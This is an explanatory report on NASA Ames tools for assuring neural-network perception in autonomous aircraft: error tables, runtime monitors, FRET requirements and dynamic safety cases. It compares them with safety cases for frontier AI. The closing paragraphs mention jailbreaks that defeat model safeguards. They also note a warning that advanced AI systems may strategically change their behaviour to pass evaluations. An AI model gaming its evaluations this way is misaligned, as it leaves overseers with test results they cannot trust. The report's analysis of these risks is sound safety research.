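The monitor accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1 per cent. Heading accuracy was 76 per cent on the accepted images, compared with about 70 per cent on the full set, and the probability of leaving the taxiway fell. But the improvement was modest, as the monitor rejected only 1,143 of the 3,333 images for which TaxiNet put the heading in the wrong band, about a third. It also rejected 840 images for which the heading was right, though the position may have been wrong for some of them.

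### Bright and dark

A single table for all 11,108 images does not show how TaxiNet's accuracy varies with lighting. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the images by lighting and found that heading accuracy was 91.25 per cent in bright images and 53.87 per cent in dark ones. In dark images, when the aircraft was centred and heading straight, TaxiNet's estimate was "centred and heading left" more often than it was correct.

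They made a separate table for each kind of lighting and defined a scenario as 20 steps under one kind of lighting. For each scenario, they calculated once the probability of the aircraft going from any state to any other, or to an error, which here means exceeding either the 8-metre or the 35-degree limit. They could then analyse a series of scenarios by multiplying the matrices of these probabilities, instead of starting from scratch. The table shows the highest probability of an error over two scenarios in a row, for two kinds of start. In each case, the aircraft's starting state fits the description with a probability of at least 0.9, and they assumed the worst case for the remaining probability.

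| Lighting | Start centred and straight | Start within 4.8 metres of the line, any heading |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 | 0.462 |

The pooled figure of 0.307 would be wrong for almost any real journey, because pooling is equivalent to assuming that the lighting changes at random at every step. The figure is ten times the correct value for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and little more than half the correct value for one that taxis in the dark.

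Operators may not know in advance how many scenarios an aircraft will go through, or in what order. If the probability of an error in one scenario is at most *e*, and an aircraft that gets through it always ends in a state where the same limit applies to the next one, then the probability of getting through *k* scenarios without an error is at least (1 − *e*)^*k*. The probability of an error is therefore at most 1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*. Watson and colleagues showed that *e* = 0.01 meets these conditions in bright light if the aircraft starts from a suitable state. With that value, the bound is 0.096 for 10 scenarios and 0.634 for 100.

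For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they used *e* = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.518 for two scenarios and 0.974 for ten. The two-scenario bound is lower than the 0.551 in the table because it excludes starts from which a single scenario would carry a risk above 0.306. The true probability may be well below the bound, but a bound of 0.974 is too high to show that taxiing in changing light is safe.

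### What the probabilities depend on

All these figures assume that the images represent what the camera will record in use, and that their distribution does not change. The 2025 analysis allows for a change between bright and dark, but makes the same assumptions within each condition. If most of the dark images came from clear nights, the table for dark conditions would be unreliable in fog. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes, such as dusk, to future work.

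The tables may also miss rare mistakes because they are based on a limited sample. TaxiNet never estimated "right" for an aircraft heading left in 2,101 images, so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero. But a mistake that occurs on average once in 1,000 images would be absent from about one in eight samples of that size. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for sampling error, but left out transitions that they had not observed. They could not extend this calculation beyond four steps within two hours.

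A more serious weakness is that the chain draws a new estimate at every step, as if each mistake were independent of the last. Successive pictures of a taxiway are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one wrong estimate will probably cause the next, and multiplying 0.27, 0.20 and 0.17 would understate the risk. The monitor has the same problem. If each picture independently has a 17.9 per cent chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row should happen about three times in 100 million, but heavy rain could make such runs common.

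The aircraft model is also coarse. It has 15 states besides the errors, ignores speed, and always moves the aircraft the same way for a given state and command. Watson and colleagues advise taking the error probabilities "with a grain of salt". The comparison between bright and dark is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because both figures come from the same aircraft model and the underlying difference in accuracy is large.

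AdaStress, another tool from the division, can work with a much more detailed simulator because it does not try to cover every case. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to choose disturbances such as gusts of wind or sensor noise. The rewards favour disturbances that lead to a failure and are likely to occur in practice. When the search finds a failure, engineers can replay the plausible sequence of events that led to it and try to prevent it. The search can miss failures, so finding none does not prove that there are none. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out the same limit in VerifAI, a tool from outside NASA that can find counterexamples to a system's safety but cannot guarantee that the system is safe.

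## How is the evidence made into a safety case, and what has AI safety research taken from it?

Proofs about a neural network, tables of its errors and searches for failures each support a different claim. A safety case has to show that these claims together cover the aircraft's hazards. The division has built tools for most steps in this process, from writing requirements to revising the argument once the aircraft is in service.

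### One requirement, from English to code

Suppose an aircraft taxis using a camera and a neural network like TaxiNet, and must stay within 8 metres of the centre line. Its engineers want it to brake before it reaches that limit, so they write, "The aircraft shall brake when it is more than 6 metres from the line." This requirement does not specify how soon the brakes must come on.

FRET makes the engineers decide. As Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues explain in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, users write in a restricted English called FRETish. A requirement has up to six parts: the scope (for example, a mode of operation), a condition, the component responsible, the word "shall", the timing and the response. The engineers could write:

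```
whenever distance > 6 brake_controller shall
within 2 seconds satisfy brakes_on
```

If the requirement left out the timing, FRET would default to "eventually", and an aircraft that braked only after rolling onto the grass would still meet it.

FRET then translates the sentence into temporal logic. In simplified form, the result is:

```
G ( distance > 6  →  F[0,2] brakes_on )
```

G means "at every moment", and F[0,2] means "now or at some moment in the next two seconds". A monitor on the aircraft cannot look ahead, so FRET also produces a version about the past:

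```
H ( O[2,2] (distance > 6)  →  O[0,2] brakes_on )
```

H means "at every moment so far", O[2,2] means "exactly two seconds ago" and O[0,2] means "at some moment in the last two seconds". If the aircraft passes 6 metres at 10.0 seconds and brakes at 11.5, it meets the requirement. If the brakes are still off at 12.0, the monitor reports a violation.

*From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) shows how easily a requirement written in English can be wrong. Its example comes from ICAROUS, NASA software that flies unmanned aircraft without constant human supervision. The paper describes a setting that keeps other aircraft at least 250 feet away horizontally "and" 50 feet vertically, but the formal requirement has "or". Read literally, "and" would forbid flying a mile directly above another aircraft.

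Their project connected FRET to two more tools, Ogma and Copilot. Ogma, which NASA's Langley and Ames centers developed together, turns the formula about the past into a specification in the Copilot language, and Copilot's compiler turns that into C code for the monitor. Engineers must also tell Ogma which signal in the aircraft's software corresponds to each name in the requirement, because a correct formula connected to the wrong signal would be useless. The monitor cannot intervene itself, so in the ICAROUS design it alerts an operator, who can return the aircraft to a safe state.

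R2U2 is an alternative that runs as a separate program and reads the messages that other programs already exchange, so engineers do not have to change the software they are monitoring. It can combine temporal logic with probabilistic diagnosis of faults. On a rover at Ames, it ran once a second to keep the extra load small. Checking once a second would be too infrequent for the taxiing aircraft, which could stray past 6 metres and return between two checks.

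### A small argument

AdvoCATE links requirements like this one to the hazards they are meant to control. Its users draw a bow-tie diagram, with causes on the left, a hazard in the middle and consequences on the right, and place barriers along the paths between them. For the invented aircraft, the cause is a wrong estimate from the camera network, the hazard is being more than 6 metres from the line, and the consequence is leaving the taxiway, with automatic braking as the barrier between the hazard and the consequence.

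Users then write the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows claims, reasoning and evidence as connected boxes. The main claim might be that automatic braking keeps the aircraft within 8 metres of the line when it taxis at up to 3 metres per second and points no more than 10 degrees away from the line. This claim rests on three smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The brakes come on within two seconds whenever the distance exceeds 6 metres | Model checking of the controller, tests, monitor records |
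| The aircraft then stops before it reaches 8 metres | Calculation, braking trials on wet and dry surfaces |
| The brake controller's distance reading does not come from the camera network | Design review |

The second claim shows why the main claim needs a speed limit. At 3 metres per second and 10 degrees, the aircraft drifts about 1 metre sideways in two seconds. If the brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it drifts another 0.4 metres while stopping and ends up about 7.4 metres from the line. At 5 metres per second it would end up at 8.8 metres, even though the brakes came on in time and the monitor reported nothing. The third claim matters because a camera error that makes the aircraft drift could otherwise also prevent the brake controller from detecting the drift.

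In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai describe how AdvoCATE automates some of this work, such as filling in standard argument patterns and checking that an argument is well formed. People still have to decide whether the evidence is good enough. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases*, Ewen Denney acknowledged that the team had experience writing safety cases but not evaluating them.

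Safety cases originated outside Ames. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. They spread further after a 1990 report on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster recommended them for offshore installations.

### When operating data weaken a claim

Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, proposed in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* that a safety case should change as a system operates. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the three with coining the term "dynamic safety cases".

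*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives a worked example with illustrative numbers. An aircraft uses a camera to steer along a runway, and one barrier switches off the perception network when it becomes unreliable. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, which gives an initial reliability estimate of 0.75. To clear the runway faster, operators then let the aircraft stray further before the switch-off, and the barrier fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi runs. It has now worked in 30 of 42 tests and runs combined, which lowers the estimate to 0.71.

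The four failures also raise the estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings, from 0.05 to 0.067. Together, the two changes raise the probability of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a factor of 1.49. Most of the rise comes from the markings estimate, and the rest from the barrier. The official risk category stays at "low", so a manager who looked only at the category would not see the increase.

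If the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, 15 times the original figure and above the permitted level. This can happen before any aircraft leaves the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin practical drift, and compare it to driving with traffic that exceeds the speed limit.

The method's estimate changes slowly when the test record is long. With 2,400 successes in 3,200 tests, the same four failures would lower the estimate only from 0.750 to 0.7495. Engineers therefore also need a direct alarm, such as the limit of two failures in ten runs that Denney and Pai set for this barrier.

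Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) write in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that if the risk rises but stays below the permitted level, engineers can improve a barrier or accept the risk. If it exceeds that level, operation should stop. AdvoCATE can also colour each claim green, orange or red as data come in, and under the strict rules one red claim turns the claim above it red. For the invented aircraft, a few reports of late braking could therefore undermine the main claim.

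Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that practical applications of such cases "remain scarce".

### Who uses the tools

Denney and Pai report using AdvoCATE with their colleagues for safety assurance in real unmanned aircraft projects. FRET has users in crewed aviation too. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes how researchers used it to write requirements for the software controller of a civilian turbofan engine, which an industrial partner supplied.

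In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues used the whole set of tools on Troupe, an Ames project to build a fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together. One hazard was a rover having a wrong estimate of its position. The engineers specified two controls to filter out large position errors and initially assumed that each would catch 99 per cent of them. In a test, they left a rover on a table for a minute, then moved it around and off the table. The Copilot monitor reported violations when the position and speed readings became implausible.

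The test showed that the monitors worked on real hardware, but it was far too small to check the 99 per cent figure. The results appeared on the ground control screens, and the team left a direct connection to AdvoCATE for later. Until then, a person would have to notice a violation and revise the safety case.

*Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, Brat's closeout summary of the division's work in this area, lists organisations that each tool has reached. Some of them are listed below.

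| Tool | Companies | Public bodies and research institutions |
|---|---|---|
| FRET | Lockheed, GE, Galois, Bosch | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Nuclear Regulatory Commission, CERN, Japan's space agency |
| AdvoCATE | Boeing and "many" others | FAA, the defence research agency DARPA, British universities |
| R2U2 | Boeing | Germany's aerospace center, University of Iowa |
| Ogma | None listed | Spanish universities |

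Brat mostly does not say how these organisations used the tools, so an entry could mean anything from a trial to daily use. The exception is GE, which built AdaStress into its own testing software.

The division's researchers also helped the FAA and the Department of Transportation with guidelines from the FAA or from SAE G-34, an industry committee on AI in aviation. Pai contributed research on how to define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. The division commented on the Defense Department's draft guidance for testing autonomous systems. This work shows that regulators wanted the researchers' advice, but it doesn't show how much of it they adopted.

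### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, should write safety cases before major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Writing out the safety argument would expose gaps in it. Safety cases would also suit a fast-moving industry better than fixed rules, because developers could choose new methods as long as they justified them.

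The simplest argument is that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Experts set a limit for each dangerous capability, such as helping to make biological weapons, and tests show that the model stays below it. Once a model exceeds a limit, its developer has to argue instead that safeguards will contain it or that it will not misuse its capabilities. Buhl and colleagues warned that there were no well-established methods for supporting such arguments.

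The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also promoted safety cases. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the institute suggest that engineers could consult an evolving safety case during development, and that a team responding to a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) could use it to decide whether the safeguards are still sufficient. They also admit that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases", partly because nobody knows how best to word the main claim.

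By 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues, who cite versions from 2024 and 2025. The frameworks are weaker evidence of what the companies do in practice than of their policies. The worked examples that Feakins and colleagues discuss are sketches and templates, not complete cases for released models.

Feakins and colleagues argue that the frontier AI field has adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the method. They say its safety cases mainly justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing seriously wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want developers to identify hazards at the start, reduce them through choices about training data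 and design, record the remaining risk, and keep doing this until the model is retired. They also found a template that links evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without arguing why the evidence is sufficient.

The best reply is that the field's guidance already asks for much of this. Buhl, Sett and colleagues called a safety case a living document. They told developers to start it when planning a training run, use it to choose safeguards, and update it after release if, for example, someone finds a new jailbreak. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but consider it too brief. Their criticism therefore applies more to the published sketches than to the guidance.

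Another difficulty is that a developer who changes the training data often has to train and test the model to learn the effect, whereas an engineer can calculate the effect of thickening a turbine blade. This is partly why testing happens late. Feakins and colleagues have not solved the problem either. Their sample argument covers development, deployment and monitoring, but its evidence is mostly placeholders such as "X%". Still, their case for starting early is stronger if models can behave well in tests but not elsewhere, because records of how developers built a model do not depend on its test behaviour.

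### What came from Ames

The documented links between the division and this debate are slight. Buhl, Sett and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli on measuring confidence in safety cases, in a footnote alongside work by others. Feakins and colleagues cite the paper on dynamic safety cases to support their point that safety cases should not become fixed standards. This is the most direct link, because Habli is an author of both the citing and the cited paper. It connects Ames, through York, to a critique of frontier AI safety cases, but not to any developer's practice.

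Other researchers have also built on the division's software. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) presents a FRET-based tool for managing social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Brat lists no frontier AI developer among the users of the division's tools. The closest entry is Loon, a Google balloon project listed among the division's industrial collaborators.

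Much of the other overlap between AI safety research and the Ames work is resemblance rather than borrowing. Buhl, Sett and colleagues advise developers to track how often a safeguard works after release and compare it with the estimate in the safety case. Denney and Pai do the same for a barrier on an aircraft, but Buhl and colleagues credit the idea to Philip Koopman, who works on self-driving car safety. Buhl and colleagues take their definition of a safety case from a 2007 British Ministry of Defence standard, as do Feakins and colleagues.

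### An edge in metres

The two fields also differ in what they can measure. Engineers can measure whether an aircraft has crossed the edge of a taxiway, so Denney and Pai can set a target such as one departure from the runway per million taxi operations. Demonstrating that rate directly, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three million operations without a departure. Engineers instead estimate how often each cause occurs and how often each barrier fails, then combine the estimates.

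Buhl, Sett and colleagues offer a comparable target for frontier AI of less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. But a general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks from which to work out how it could cause such an event. Its barriers are also harder to measure than an aircraft's brakes, because people deliberately search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards and can share one that works with thousands of others. A failure rate measured before such a prompt spreads may be useless afterwards.

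Denney and Pai can add 32 flight tests to 10 taxi runs because they assume that the tests represent normal operation. A network that processes camera images gives the same output for the same image whether or not anyone is testing it, but Buhl, Sett and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems may change their behaviour strategically to pass evaluations. If a model does this, more tests of the same kind make the estimate based on them look more certain without making it more accurate.
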